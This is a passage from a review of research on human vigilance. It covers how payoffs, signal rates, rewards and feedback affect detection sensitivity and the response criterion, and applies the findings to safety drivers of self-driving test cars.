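Reece tried to hold the criterion steady by changing the proportion of signals. In two groups, signals increased during the session, from four to ten per quarter-hour in one and from seven to 13 in the other. β still rose, but less than in the control groups. Detections held steady on the first three days, while they clearly fell in the control groups. Each group had only four students, and Reece ran no significance tests, so this is suggestive at best. In a second experiment, with a visual task, Reece also steadied the criterion by keeping the real signals equally rare and making dummy signals, which called for no response, more common as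 the session went on.

*Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring* gives some support from a larger sample. Its 48 participants watched a panel for an hour under one of three conditions: one signal for every nine non-signals, equal numbers of each, or a change from the first proportion to the second. The changing proportion led to intermediate detection, and the usual decline appeared when signals stayed rare.

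The proportion of signals seems to move the criterion more reliably than payoffs do. A company can hardly make its test cars fail more often to keep its drivers ready, but it could stage harmless failures or test drivers in a simulator. Either would change how often drivers expect a failure without changing their pay.

### Why payoffs have so little grip

Payoffs may be weak because a badly placed criterion costs the monitor little. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that, with equally common signals and non-signals and symmetrical payoffs, misplacing the criterion by a full standard deviation reduces expected earnings by about 10% or less, whatever the d′. They concluded that payoffs are "rather feeble" instructions, because people lose little by not following them.

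Rare signals can make the problem worse. Suppose the earlier monitor, with a d′ of 3 and a weight of 100, earns 100 points for each hit and one for each correct rejection, with no penalties. Over 100,000 events, the ideal criterion yields about 106,400 points. A criterion one standard deviation too strict catches 39 signals instead of 77 but yields about 103,800 points, just 2.5% less. A monitor who never responds earns 99,900, 6% less than the ideal.

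A second scheme pays nothing for correct rejections and deducts one point for each false alarm. The weight on signals is still 100, so β* is the same. A monitor using the ideal criterion now earns about 6,500 points, one using the stricter criterion earns about 3,900, and one who never responds earns nothing. The stricter monitor loses about 2,600 points under either scheme. But if people judge a loss relative to their total earnings, the second scheme gives them much more reason to care about it. A safety driver's wage works like the payment for correct rejections, since it is paid for every hour in which nothing happens, and a small bonus for good takeovers may look trivial beside it.

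The obvious remedy is to raise the stakes, as Winterfeldt and Edwards recommend. They mention an earlier experiment in which up to $10 depended on a single response. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor does not change the ideal criterion, but it increases the money lost by being far from it. Winterfeldt and Edwards wrote in 1973 that nobody had yet run the obvious experiments on how steep payoffs must be to change behaviour, so the weak results of Williges and Guralnick may partly reflect weak incentives.

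### Can a payoff raise measured sensitivity?

The theory assumes that people already use all the evidence they can get. Payoffs may also persuade them to try harder, and Winterfeldt and Edwards list motivation, meaning keeping the subject awake and attentive, as a separate purpose of rewards. They found mixed evidence. Several studies reported the same d′ under different payoffs and levels of motivation, but Watson and Clopton found in 1969 that payoffs affected the detection rate, and Calfee found in 1970 that they affected d′ itself.

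Like fewer lapses, a steadier criterion can raise measured d′ without any sharpening of perception. If the cut-off wanders randomly from event to event, with a standard deviation of s on the same scale as the evidence, then

measured d′ = true d′ / √(1 + s²)

A monitor with a true d′ of 2.0 and an s of 1 will appear to have a d′ of only 1.4. In the cases that Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated, this much wandering of the criterion reduces the monitor's expected earnings by less than 10%, so a person with little at stake has little reason to prevent it. Higher stakes might steady the criterion and bring the measured d′ back towards 2.0 without improving the monitor's sight or hearing.

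The distinction matters less to employers, since a steadier monitor catches more signals for the same number of false alarms. But it limits what money can achieve. Once the monitor's criterion is steady and the lapses have stopped, payoffs cannot improve detection any further, and they cannot make an ambiguous scene clearer.

### Rewards for finding rare targets

The same problem occurs in visual search, where people look through a cluttered image for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan, and say whether it is there. In the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that began this work, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1% (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later studies found that when targets are rare, d′ stays much the same,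 but the criterion becomes stricter and people give up searching sooner.

In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied both how often a target appeared and how much people gained or lost by finding or missing it. People were less likely to detect rarer targets, but larger rewards restored their performance. They quickly learned a strategy that came close to maximising their expected reward. Earlier researchers had concluded that people respond too little to rewards. Navalpakkam and colleagues argue that those researchers assumed a reward's value to people rises in proportion to its size, whereas a reward ten times larger need not feel ten times as good. Once they allowed for this, their model accurately predicted detection at every combination of frequency and reward.

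That is the strongest evidence that a well-designed payoff can overcome rarity, and it fits the formula closely. However, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) note in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, reported contradictory findings.

Their own experiments fall in between. Online participants kept three possible targets in mind and had to respond within one second to earn a reward. Of 400 displays, 140 contained the most common target and only 20 the rarest. In one experiment, the rarest target earned 7 points, the next rarest 2 and the most common 1. In another, every target earned 2 points. People found the rarest target faster and missed it less often when it was worth more, but they still did better with the most common target, which was worth least. The comparison between the two experiments was exploratory, and points earned only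 entries in a £25 lottery, so larger rewards might have had a larger effect.

Pay could also reduce misses by improving search. If money made people look in more informative places, they would collect better evidence and their d′ would rise, which would be sharper detection in a useful sense. Nowakowska and colleagues tested this by comparing people's eye movements with an efficient strategy. Neither a financial incentive nor time pressure made the eye movements more efficient, and most people kept making many unnecessary fixations. Practice helped slightly, with or without a reward. Safety drivers also have to decide where to look, and these results suggest that a company would do better to train that skill than to pay for it.

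Telling people why a task matters, or asking them to pledge effort, may have some of the same effect as paying them. In one of the experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people with no medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses among other participants who searched for letters, but it made no difference with mammograms, perhaps because everybody already knew that missing a cancer is serious. A pledge might add little for safety drivers for the same reason, since they already know that missing a pedestrian is serious.

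Most search experiments show a still picture and ask for an answer within seconds. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, point out how much this differs from continuous surveillance, such as a lifeguard's. A driver on the road, unlike someone searching a picture, has to notice when there is something to decide.

### The payoffs in a testing job

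A safety driver has a payoff matrix even without a bonus. Failing to intervene when needed may lead to a crash, while intervening unnecessarily may mean a spoiled test, a form to fill in or having to explain the decision to an engineer. Tesla instructed its Project Rodeo drivers to push the software to its limit, which gave them more reason not to step in early. Uber also had its own rule on when to intervene.

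Small changes in how bad a needless takeover feels to the driver can have large effects. If an ideal driver with a weight of 100 comes to feel that each needless takeover is ten times as bad, the weight falls to 10. In the table, the driver then catches 49 signals in 100 instead of 77, even though nobody has told the driver to tolerate danger and the driver's judgement is unchanged. Needless takeovers would also fall by about 90%, which the company could easily mistake for an improvement in its drivers' skill.

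The driver's own experience may have the same effect. Many missed failures will end harmlessly, because the software recovers or another road user gets out of the way. If only one miss in 50 has a consequence the driver notices, misses will seem far less serious than they are, while every needless takeover may still bring a question from the engineers. A company can correct some of this for free by not counting needless takeovers against its drivers. If correct rejections earn nothing extra, halving the penalty for a needless takeover has the same effect in the formula as doubling the payoff for catching a failure.

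Going further and paying for every takeover would be a mistake. Drivers would earn money even for needless takeovers, and if the bonus outweighed the trouble of taking over, they would do best to take over constantly. Paying only for justified takeovers avoids this, but somebody has to decide afterwards which ones were justified, often without knowing what the car would have done. Needless takeovers can also be dangerous, for instance if the driver brakes hard in front of another vehicle.

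Putting a heavier weight on signals can make up for most of the detections lost to inattention, but it causes many needless takeovers. An ideal driver with a weight of 100 catches 77 of every 100 signals when always attentive, but only about 61 when inattentive a fifth of the time. Raising the weight to 1,000 brings the inattentive driver back up to about 75, with about 5,300 needless takeovers per 100,000 events.

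## Can money stop performance from falling during a watch?

Paying people for good monitoring often raises their average performance, but it does not necessarily stop their performance from falling as the watch goes on. Psychologists have studied whether pay can prevent this fall, called the vigilance decrement, to test rival explanations of it.

### Why performance falls

According to resource theory, monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can be replenished. The theory is supported by evidence that performance declines more when images are degraded or when the task demands more of memory. If the theory is right, a reward could still raise performance from the first minute by making people try harder, but it should not slow the decline. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, note that a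 reward might even speed up the decline, since greater effort would use up the supply sooner.

According to mindlessness theory, also known as underload theory, performance falls instead because the task is so monotonous that people get bored and their minds wander. If so, a reward should help bring their attention back. In 2008, Helton and Warm suggested as a compromise that boredom helps explain how many signals people detect overall, but not why they detect fewer as time passes.

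The opportunity-cost account, which Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues published in 2013, explains the decline without assuming a mental resource that runs out. The mental processes needed for monitoring can handle only a few things at once, so monitoring keeps a person from thinking about other things. Once something else seems more valuable, staying on the task starts to feel like effort, and attention moves elsewhere. A reward could therefore prevent the decline if it stayed more valuable than the alternatives until the end of the watch.

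Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a related account in 2015, called resource control. They hold that the total supply of attention stays the same, but that people mind-wander by default and need to exert control to stay on the task. People exert less control as they come to feel that the gain does not justify the effort, so a reward should help here too. The account also predicts that mind-wandering becomes more deliberate over time. Robison (2018) tested this in *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives* by interrupting people to ask what they were thinking about. Contrary to this prediction, unintentional mind-wandering increased faster than the intentional kind in two experiments.

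Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, doubt the strict version of resource theory because easier tasks sometimes produce a steeper decline and because motivation demonstrably plays a part. They also note that people attend best at a moderate level of arousal and do worse when drowsy or overexcited. A very large stake could therefore conceivably make attention worse.

Reward experiments can provide evidence against resource theory more easily than for it. If a reward stops the decline, attentional resources cannot have run out in that time, but if performance still falls, the reward may have been too small.

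### Paying for each response

In 1964 Bergum and Lehr compared 20 people who were paid a reward for monitoring with 20 who were not. The rewarded group did better early on, but after the researchers withdrew the reward it did worse than the group that had never had one. People used to the reward may have found monitoring less worthwhile without it, or they may have worn themselves out, so the result does not distinguish between the theories. It does suggest that a company that introduces a bonus and later removes it could end up with less attentive drivers than it had before. Because the comparison concerns detections, it does not establish whether d′ or the response criterion changed.

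In 2014, Esterman and colleagues measured d′ with a task that produces a decline within ten minutes. Photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another, with a new one every 800 milliseconds. People press a key for each city (90% of the pictures) and hold back for each mountain (10%). Holding back for a mountain counts as a hit, and failing to press for a city counts as a false alarm.

One of the four groups received no reward. The second could shorten the session by doing well, and the third earned money according to performance. The fourth also earned money and occasionally saw a running total. All three rewarded groups had a higher d′ than the unrewarded group, and the timing of their responses varied less. But d′ fell and timing became more erratic in all four groups, at rates the researchers could not distinguish. The compromise between boredom and depletion predicts this pattern.

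The result from Esterman and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because their experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on how fast performance fell. They chose groups of 18 because earlier attempts to change the vigilance decrement had produced very large effects, averaging 1.18 standard deviations. A comparison of two groups that size would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about seven times in ten. They also cite at least one precedent for a larger benefit, a 1962 experiment by Sipowicz, Ware and Baker on reward and knowledge of results, in which people maintained their attention for over two hours.

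### One loss that could come at any time

Esterman and colleagues also suggested that the opportunity-cost account could explain the 2014 result. When each response earns or loses a few cents, the total still at stake shrinks as the task nears its end. People's attention may therefore have drifted because they had less and less money left to win or lose.

In 2016 they tested this by giving people $18 at the start and threatening to take it away in one of two ways. In the small-loss version, each press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the looming-loss version, people lost the whole $18 if they pressed for one special mountain with a green border. The researchers told them it would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes, and the analysis covered only those ten minutes. In both versions, holding back for a mountain saved the money only if the person had also pressed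 for the city just before it, so people could not keep their money by never pressing.

Each participant did two sessions. In the first experiment, they spent about 20 minutes filling in questionnaires between the two. The table shows how fast d′ changed in each session.

| Version | Order | People | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | First | 18 | −0.105 |
| Small losses | First | 18 | −0.08 |
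| Small losses | Second, after looming loss | 17 | −0.07 |
| Looming loss | First, before small losses | 17 | −0.105 |
| Looming loss | First, before another looming loss | 18 | −0.03 |
| Looming loss | Second, after small losses | 18 | −0.01 |
| Looming loss | Second, after no reward | 18 | 0.00 |
| Looming loss | Second, after another looming loss | 18 | +0.02 |

In three groups of people who had already done a session, the looming loss removed the decline. Practice alone does not explain this, because d′ still fell in the group that did the small-loss version second. Variability of response times followed the same pattern, and in the last of the three groups, response times became less variable during the session.

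The looming loss worked much less reliably with newcomers. d′ fell steeply in one group and slightly in the other. The average fall was about 0.07 a minute, close to the figure for small losses. Esterman and colleagues report no significant decline in the group with the slight fall, but with 18 people the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.075 and +0.01. They suggest that a new task makes extra demands, which may deplete resources, or that people need some experience of a task before they can judge how demanding it will be. The group with the steep decline also started unusually well and so had further to fall.

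Average d′ was about the same in all the rewarded conditions of both studies, so the looming loss did not improve overall performance more than the other rewards did. In the group that went from no reward to a looming loss, d′ rose from 2.87 to 3.76. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since d′ also rose, from 3.05 to 3.36, in the group that did the looming-loss version twice.

The theoretical conclusion depends on how people think about the money. Esterman and colleagues reason that the looming loss kept the stake constant, because $18 remained at risk until the special mountain appeared. But a person might instead think about how much money depends on paying attention for the next minute. With small losses, that amount is always about $1.80, because about seven mountains appear each minute. With a looming loss, it rises during the session. If people expect a 12-minute session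 in which the special mountain is equally likely to appear at any point, the chance that it appears in the next minute is one in 12 at the start and one in three after nine minutes without it.

| Minutes gone | Small losses: total left at risk | Small losses: at risk in next minute | Looming loss: total left at risk | Looming loss: at risk in next minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18.00 | $1.80 | $18 | $1.50 |
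| 3 | $12.60 | $1.80 | $18 | $2.00 |
| 6 | $7.20 | $1.80 | $18 | $3.00 |
| 9 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $18 | $6.00 |

On this second account, the threat of loss gave people a growing reason to concentrate rather than holding their motivation constant, and this may have masked a tendency for performance to decline. It could also help explain why the effect was stronger in second sessions, when people had a better idea of how long the task would last and could tell when time was running out. The group that improved during its second session had already seen the special mountain arrive late. The experiment still counts against the strictest form of resource theory, because people who had exhausted their resources could not respond to a growing incentive either. But a constant threat may be less effective than the experiment suggests.

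### What the looming loss changed

Lapses can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, and their effect on scores in this task depends on the kind of lapse. People are supposed to press for cities and not for mountains, so a person who falls asleep and presses nothing scores a hit on every mountain and a false alarm on every city, while a person who presses out of habit misses the mountains. A safety driver who falls asleep misses everything. But the task and safety driving both require people to break a habit when something rare happens.

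Ritz, DeGutis and colleagues reanalysed data on 99 people from the 2014 and 2016 studies to find out what the rewards had changed (*An evidence accumulation model of motivational and developmental influences over sustained attention*, 2020). In their model, a person gathers noisy evidence about each picture until it reaches a threshold, and then decides. More noise makes responses less accurate and more erratic, while a higher threshold makes people slower and more careful.

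Every kind of reward was associated with less noise in the evidence, but rewards made practically no difference to the threshold. During the session, noise on the city pictures increased in people who had no reward and in people who earned and lost money picture by picture, but it stayed level in people who faced a looming loss. The threshold rose over time by about the same amount in all three groups. The results on lapses were inconclusive, because their estimated frequency differed somewhat between groups but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. People with more lapses also had noisier evidence, and Ritz and colleagues think both may reflect distraction.

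This looks like a real improvement in the quality of people's attention, and it appeared with only a minute of practice before the session. However, the threshold measures how much evidence people want before they decide either way, which is different from the response criterion. The nearest equivalent of the criterion would be a starting bias towards pressing or holding back, which the model left out because people made too few errors on mountains to estimate it. The model also overestimated accuracy, most of all on mountains, so it is least reliable for the rare events, which matter most for a safety driver.

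### Paying people who are already tired

Another way to test for depletion is to wait until performance has fallen and then offer an incentive. Hopstaken and colleagues did this in 2015, after people had worked at a task for two hours. By then, people were performing worse and their pupils were widening less in response to each stimulus, a response psychologists use as a sign of mental effort. When the researchers introduced an incentive, both performance and the pupil response recovered. Esterman and colleagues take this as a sign that people still had resources left.

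Reteig and colleagues found that money only partly restored performance. Their participants worked for 80 minutes without a break, and after 60 minutes the researchers unexpectedly offered them money for better performance. Participants then reported being as motivated as they had been at the start. Their performance improved but did not return to its original level, and in the last ten minutes it fell to its lowest point of the session. If lost motivation were the only cause of the decline, restoring motivation should have reversed it. Some of the decline seems to have another cause, though participants may have overstated their motivation.

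Both experiments also interrupted a long, monotonous task with news, as Norman Mackworth's telephone message did. A comparison group that received an equally surprising message that didn't mention money would show whether the money or the interruption helped. Timing such an offer to a safety driver would be difficult because somebody would have to know when the driver's attention had slipped, and even then the benefit might last only a few minutes.

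### Faster responses

Several other experiments used the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people wait for a signal that comes every few seconds and respond as fast as they can. The task measures their speed, how much it varies, and very slow responses, which researchers usually count as lapses. It has no non-signals to reject, so researchers can't use it to calculate d′ or a criterion.

Massar and colleagues found in 2016 that people performed better when each fast response earned money, and that larger rewards also affected bodily arousal. Byrne, Kokmotou and colleagues adapted the task in *The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward* (2020). Their 29 participants did three ten-minute blocks in random order. Depending on the block, a response earned nothing, 1p or 10p if it was at least as fast as the participant's own earlier median. Responses were faster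 when the reward was larger, both here and in a second experiment with 17 people, where the amount changed from trial to trial. These results are averages for whole blocks or types of trial, so they show that reward affected the level of performance, but not whether it affected the decline over time.

Byrne and colleagues also measured how much money people would give up to avoid longer monitoring. They offered people a choice between one more minute of the task and between five and 30 more minutes for £12, and adjusted the payment for the single minute until the two options seemed equally good. Everyone had to stay in the laboratory for half an hour, so nobody could leave early by choosing the short task. All the participants valued the £12 less when it required 30 minutes of work than when it required five. That fits the opportunity-cost account, though depletion would also make long tasks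 unattractive.

When an experiment tests the same people with and without pay, the unpaid periods may not be a fair baseline. If withdrawing a reward lowers performance, as Bergum and Lehr found, an unpaid block that follows a paid one will make the reward look more effective than it is. Random ordering spreads this problem across participants but does not remove it.

Robison assigned 111 students to three groups for a 30-minute session. All had the goal of keeping their average response time below 300 milliseconds and saw their average after each of the five blocks. One group would receive $10 for meeting the goal, another believed it could leave half an hour early for meeting it, and the third had no incentive. Average response times rose from 346 milliseconds in the first block to 380 in the last, and responses slower than half a second became more than twice as common. Neither incentive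 detectably changed speed, variability, lapses or the rate of decline.

Students who could leave early reported feeling more motivated and alert than those who could earn cash, but they performed no better.

The incentives may have failed because the goal was too hard. Only about one person in ten had been fast enough to meet it in Robison's earlier work. The students averaged about 348 milliseconds over the first two blocks. A student with that average would have needed to average about 268 over the remaining three to win the reward, but even the fastest fifth of the group's responses averaged 296. Students could easily see this from the feedback between blocks. Those who had fallen behind had nothing left to gain from trying, which is a reason to think about something else on the opportunity-cost account. Goals without incentives had also done little in Robison's first two experiments.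 One participant who had a goal but no feedback wrote, "My resolve to accomplish this goal gradually ebbed."

*Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention* (Garner, Shuman and Robison, 2024) reports two experiments in which one group was told that the length of the session would depend partly on performance. Response times lengthened in all groups, but less steeply in those with the incentive, whose motivation and alertness also declined less. This is evidence that rewarding each piece of good work can slow the decline in performance without threatening people with a single large loss.

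Garner and colleagues' finding also conflicts with the 2014 result, where the chance to finish early raised performance but did not change the decline. The two studies used different tasks, and the 2014 study measured d′ and variability while Garner and colleagues measured speed, so perhaps an incentive can keep people quick without keeping them accurate. Garner and colleagues found that steadier alertness statistically accounted for the slower decline, but people may report less alertness because they notice themselves slowing down, so the causation could run the other way.

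### Rewards that last for seconds

All these explanations assume that people work harder because their performance determines the reward. Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention*, asked whether a reward can improve attention even when it is unrelated to the task. Participants identified the colours of shapes, and one colour appeared nine times as often as the other. About every 20 seconds, they made a separate choice between two shapes and either won a symbolic point or did not.

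In the first experiment, with 28 students, accuracy on the rare colour was about five percentage points higher after a win than after not winning, and response times varied less. A larger online experiment found the same effects, though the improvement in accuracy was only about one and a half points. In a third experiment, 135 people pressed a key to reveal gains and losses that they could not influence. Their response times varied less after a gain, but their accuracy was not reliably higher. In all three experiments, the reduction in variability was limited to the first third of the interval, which lasted several seconds.

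These comparisons are between performance after good news and after disappointing news, so part of the difference may come from people doing worse after a loss. The effect is also too brief to keep people attentive through a shift. In the first experiment, performance declined over 50 minutes despite 100 chances to win.

Massar and colleagues found that people performed worse over a whole block with random rewards than with no rewards at all. Trach and colleagues point out that this could be true even if each reward improves performance for a few seconds, because such a brief improvement would not show in the average. Average performance matters more to an employer. Occasional rewards that do not depend on how well a driver monitors seem unlikely to help, and Massar's result suggests they might do some harm.

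### Why a crash is unlike an $18 loss

Of these incentives, the looming loss most resembles a safety driver's situation, because a mistake at one unpredictable moment loses everything. That resemblance alone does not show that the danger of a crash already gives drivers the best incentive in the literature.

Safety drivers already have a large enough stake in staying attentive. Suppose a driver has to prevent a serious crash once every 500 hours, or one minute in 30,000. To match the $1.50 that depended on the first minute of the looming-loss task, the crash would have to be as bad for the driver as losing $45,000. Killing somebody, losing one's job and facing prosecution are surely worse than that.

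But the participants in the experiment knew that the special mountain would appear within minutes, and it became more likely the longer they waited. A driver who looks away for a minute will avoid a crash 29,999 times out of 30,000. A crash may never happen, and an uneventful morning does not make one more likely in the afternoon.

Experience tends to make drivers feel safer. Suppose a driver starts with no idea how often the car fails and regards every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the driver's estimated chance of one in the next hour is 1/(n + 2), which is one in ten after an eight-hour shift and about one in 1,000 after 1,000 hours. Between those two points the perceived stake shrinks about a hundredfold, although the car and the consequences of a crash are the same. On the opportunity-cost account, the driver's own thoughts, or a phone, then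 need only a hundredth of the value to draw attention away from the road.

The experiment also lasted only about 12 minutes, and its participants were between 18 and 30 and mostly came from local universities. A mountain appeared every eight seconds or so, which gave them constant practice at the response on which the $18 depended, whereas a safety driver may go for days without needing to take over. These studies don't show that people can concentrate that well for a whole shift, let alone for months.

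Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable high reward might reduce the decline in performance in jobs such as baggage screening. A company that tests self-driving cars could similarly stage one harmless failure at a random point in every shift and pay drivers a bonus for catching it. Because drivers would know the test was coming, they would not stop thinking about the bonus as they do about the danger of a crash. The bonus would have to be large, though. Spread over eight hours, $18 comes to less than four cents a minute at the start of the shift, and matching the laboratory's $1.50 a minute would take a bonus of $720. The company would also need to keep open the possibility of another staged failure, so that drivers still had a bonus to watch for after the first.

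## Does telling monitors how well they are doing help?

Telling monitors how well they are detecting signals often improves their performance, and in some experiments it has slowed or stopped the vigilance decrement. Experimenters can easily give this feedback in a laboratory because they know which events were signals, but often nobody knows that in a test car, which makes feedback hard to give there.

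Feedback takes several forms in these experiments. A monitor may hear "correct" or "miss" straight after an event, or see a score at the end of a block of events. Some monitors get feedback only in training. Others get false feedback, which they believe is real but is unrelated to how well they did.

### Information or motivation?

Feedback could improve monitoring by giving people information. Someone who is told that a press was a false alarm learns something about what a signal does not look like and, over time, how common signals are. Feedback could also motivate people by giving them a score to beat or a sense that somebody cares about the result.

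False feedback seemed to offer a way to separate these two routes, because random praise and blame cannot teach anyone to recognise a signal. If they improve performance, they presumably do so by making people try harder. Robison and colleagues list three early studies in which false feedback helped: Weidenfeller, Baker and Ware (1962), Antonelli and Karas (1967), and one by J. F. Mackworth. In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) cite another from 1963, in which feedback unrelated to performance helped keep people's responses from slowing down, and count it as support for the motivational view.

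That inference is weaker than it looks. Success with false feedback shows that motivation can be enough, but true feedback might also help by providing information. False feedback can also make monitors believe they have missed several signals when they have not. They will probably then respond more readily, and so catch more signals without trying any harder. Ruling this out requires a count of false alarms, which a simple response-time task like the one Antonelli and Karas used does not provide. False feedback also does not always work. In 1999 Helton and colleagues told people at the end of each block that they were doing badly, regardless of how they had actually done, and found no significant effect on performance.

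The benefits of feedback can last after it stops, which is evidence that it works by giving people information and not only as a reward. In *Motivation in vigilance* (1973), Warm, Riechmann and Grasha told people whether each response had been fast enough to meet a standard, and later withdrew this feedback. It improved performance both while it lasted and afterwards. Whether the standard was high or low made little difference, which counts against the idea that feedback works by setting a demanding goal. Robison and colleagues also describe soldiers who received feedback while training to spot improvised bombs. On a later test without feedback, they did better than soldiers who had trained without it, although their performance still declined during the test.

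The skills people learn from feedback may be fairly specific. Szalma (1997) describes an experiment by Becker, Warm and Dember on simultaneous tasks and on successive ones, which require people to remember a standard. Feedback training on a simultaneous task did not help people with a successive one. Training on a successive task helped somewhat with a simultaneous one, but less than training on a simultaneous task did. A company that trains safety drivers with feedback in a simulator should therefore make sure the simulator requires the same judgements as the road.

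Diaz and Hancock tried to test the effects of information and motivation directly. Their 119 students watched pairs of digits for half an hour and pressed a key when the two digits were equal or differed by one. One group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm", together with their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a happy face after a hit and an angry face after an error. The remaining groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved" or nothing. Only the group shown its results and response times differed reliably from the group that saw nothing, and only in speed. The groups did not differ in hits, false alarms, sensitivity, response bias, or ratings of their own effort and interest.

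Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works through the quality of its information. But the faces gave people the same information about accuracy as the words did. People know whether they have just pressed the key, so they can tell that an angry face means a false alarm if they pressed it and a miss if they didn't. The only extra information the words group received was its response times, and it improved only in speed. The task was also poorly suited to finding an effect on accuracy, because performance improved during the half-hour instead of declining.

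The result fits a pattern Diaz and Hancock report from a systematic review. Feedback about accuracy tends to make people more accurate but slower, and feedback about speed tends to make them faster but less accurate. A safety driver needs to be both fast and accurate, so feedback on only one could do harm.

Feedback sometimes has no measurable effect. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports a series of experiments in which US National Guard trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps lighting up in turn and pressed a button when one failed to light. In one experiment, a green lamp told them that they had caught a signal and a red lamp that they had missed one. Twenty men got this feedback on every signal, 20 on a random half and 20 on none. The groups given more feedback did better, but the differences were not significant, and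 no benefit appeared in a later session without feedback. In another experiment, the researchers read each man's practice test score aloud from an official roster before a watch of over two hours, and this had no significant effect either.

With 20 men in a group, Bergum and Lehr had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a benefit from feedback of half a standard deviation. But their results do bear on whether feedback is just another reward, because the men who lost their feedback showed no slump like the one that followed the loss of cash rewards.

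### Sharper or more cautious?

Most of the experiments that separate sensitivity from the response criterion gave feedback after each event, and their results conflict. In 1985 Dittmar, Warm and Dember asked people to watch a vertical line on a screen and report when it was longer than usual. A tone signalled hits to one group, false alarms to another and misses to a third. Feedback on hits or false alarms raised sensitivity and reduced its decline, but feedback on misses did neither.

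Their explanation was that people can connect a tone after a hit or a false alarm with an event they have just noticed and responded to, but have little to connect with a tone after a miss, because they may not have noticed the event at all.

In *Training for vigilance* (2006), Szalma, Hancock and colleagues tested the same three kinds of feedback and a combination of all three. Their 110 students watched a shape that represented the state of a chemical plant. It appeared 30 times a minute for half an hour, and about one appearance in 15 was a signal. Depending on the group, a recorded voice said "correct", "false alarm" or "miss". The comparison group heard "saved" after every response, so that they also heard a voice.

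Sensitivity, measured by A′ (an alternative to d′), averaged 0.81 without feedback, 0.89 with feedback on hits, and 0.92 with feedback on hits, false alarms and misses together. Feedback on false alarms alone or on misses alone made no reliable difference. The combined feedback also made people clearly more conservative about reporting a signal.

The rise in A′ is probably not an artefact of this greater caution, which would tend to lower A′. Fewer lapses would not explain the pattern either, because people who stop lapsing appear readier to respond, not more cautious. This is about as close as the feedback literature comes to showing that feedback sharpens detection. It is less clear which kind of feedback helped, because the four feedback groups did not differ significantly from one another.

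Feedback on hits and feedback on false alarms give monitors the same information about their presses, so a difference in their effects would be surprising. A person who hears "correct" after every hit can infer that any other press was a false alarm, and a person who hears only about false alarms can infer that any other press was a hit. If feedback on hits works better, the reason may be the encouragement rather than the information.

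Szalma, Hancock and colleagues published a second experiment in 2006 under nearly the same title, *Training For Vigilance*. It compared continuous feedback, partial feedback and none. Both kinds of feedback made people more conservative about reporting signals, and neither raised sensitivity.

| Experiment | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dittmar, Warm and Dember, 1985 | Hits or false alarms | Higher sensitivity, with less decline |
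| Dittmar, Warm and Dember, 1985 | Misses | No gain in sensitivity |
| Szalma and colleagues, chemical plant | Hits | Higher sensitivity |
| Szalma and colleagues, chemical plant | False alarms or misses | No reliable change |
| Szalma and colleagues, chemical plant | All three | Higher sensitivity, more conservative |
| Szalma and colleagues, continuous or partial feedback | Feedback on accuracy | Same sensitivity, more conservative |

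Szalma and colleagues think the effect of each kind of feedback depends on what the task demands. Their shape display was easy to read at a glance, and sensitivity hardly declined even without feedback, so there was little decline for feedback to prevent.

Feedback does not seem to work much better when monitors have a partner. *Multiple Monitors and Knowledge of Results in Vigilance*, a 1996 study, had people work alone or in pairs on a task that required them to remember a standard. They received feedback on hits, false alarms or misses, or no feedback. Performance declined during the watch even among pairs who received feedback.

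The shift towards caution in two of these experiments matters a great deal for a safety driver. In their second experiment, Szalma and colleagues measured it with two figures that employers may find easier to use than d′ and c. Feedback raised positive predictive power, the share of responses that were justified, but lowered negative predictive power, the share of non-responses that were justified.

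The earlier example of a monitor whose criterion tightens over 15,000 events shows how this can happen. As hits fall from 84 to 69 and false alarms from about 340 to 90, the share of responses that are justified rises from 20% to 43%, which looks like an improvement. But the chance that a non-response is a missed signal also rises, from about one in 900 to one in 480. In a test car, the company would see fewer needless takeovers, but the driver would miss nearly twice as many failures. A similar imbalance seems to persist after training with feedback. Warm, Finomore and colleagues (2009), in *Effects Of Training With Knowledge Of Results On Diagnosticity In Vigilance Performance*, found that people who had trained with feedback gave more reliable reports of signals on a later test, but their judgements that no signal was present were no more reliable than before.

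Feedback may make people cautious because they learn sooner how rare signals are. If so, the effect could be much stronger on the road, where failures are far rarer than one event in 15.

However, feedback does not always push people that way. Annett and Clarkson (1964), in *The Use of Cuing in Training Tasks*, trained people to detect a faint sound. Feedback on each response increased both correct and false reports but did not improve overall ability. Training worked better when a yellow light flashed just before each signal, so that people knew when to listen and could learn what the signal sounded like. They then made more correct reports and fewer false ones on tests without the light. A blue light after every signal, whether or not the person had responded, also helped. Annett and Clarkson concluded that trainees need extra information about the signal more than about their own responses.

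### A score every minute and a half

Robison and colleagues published the largest recent test in August 2026. They gave feedback after each block instead of after each response, which is closer to what an employer could provide.

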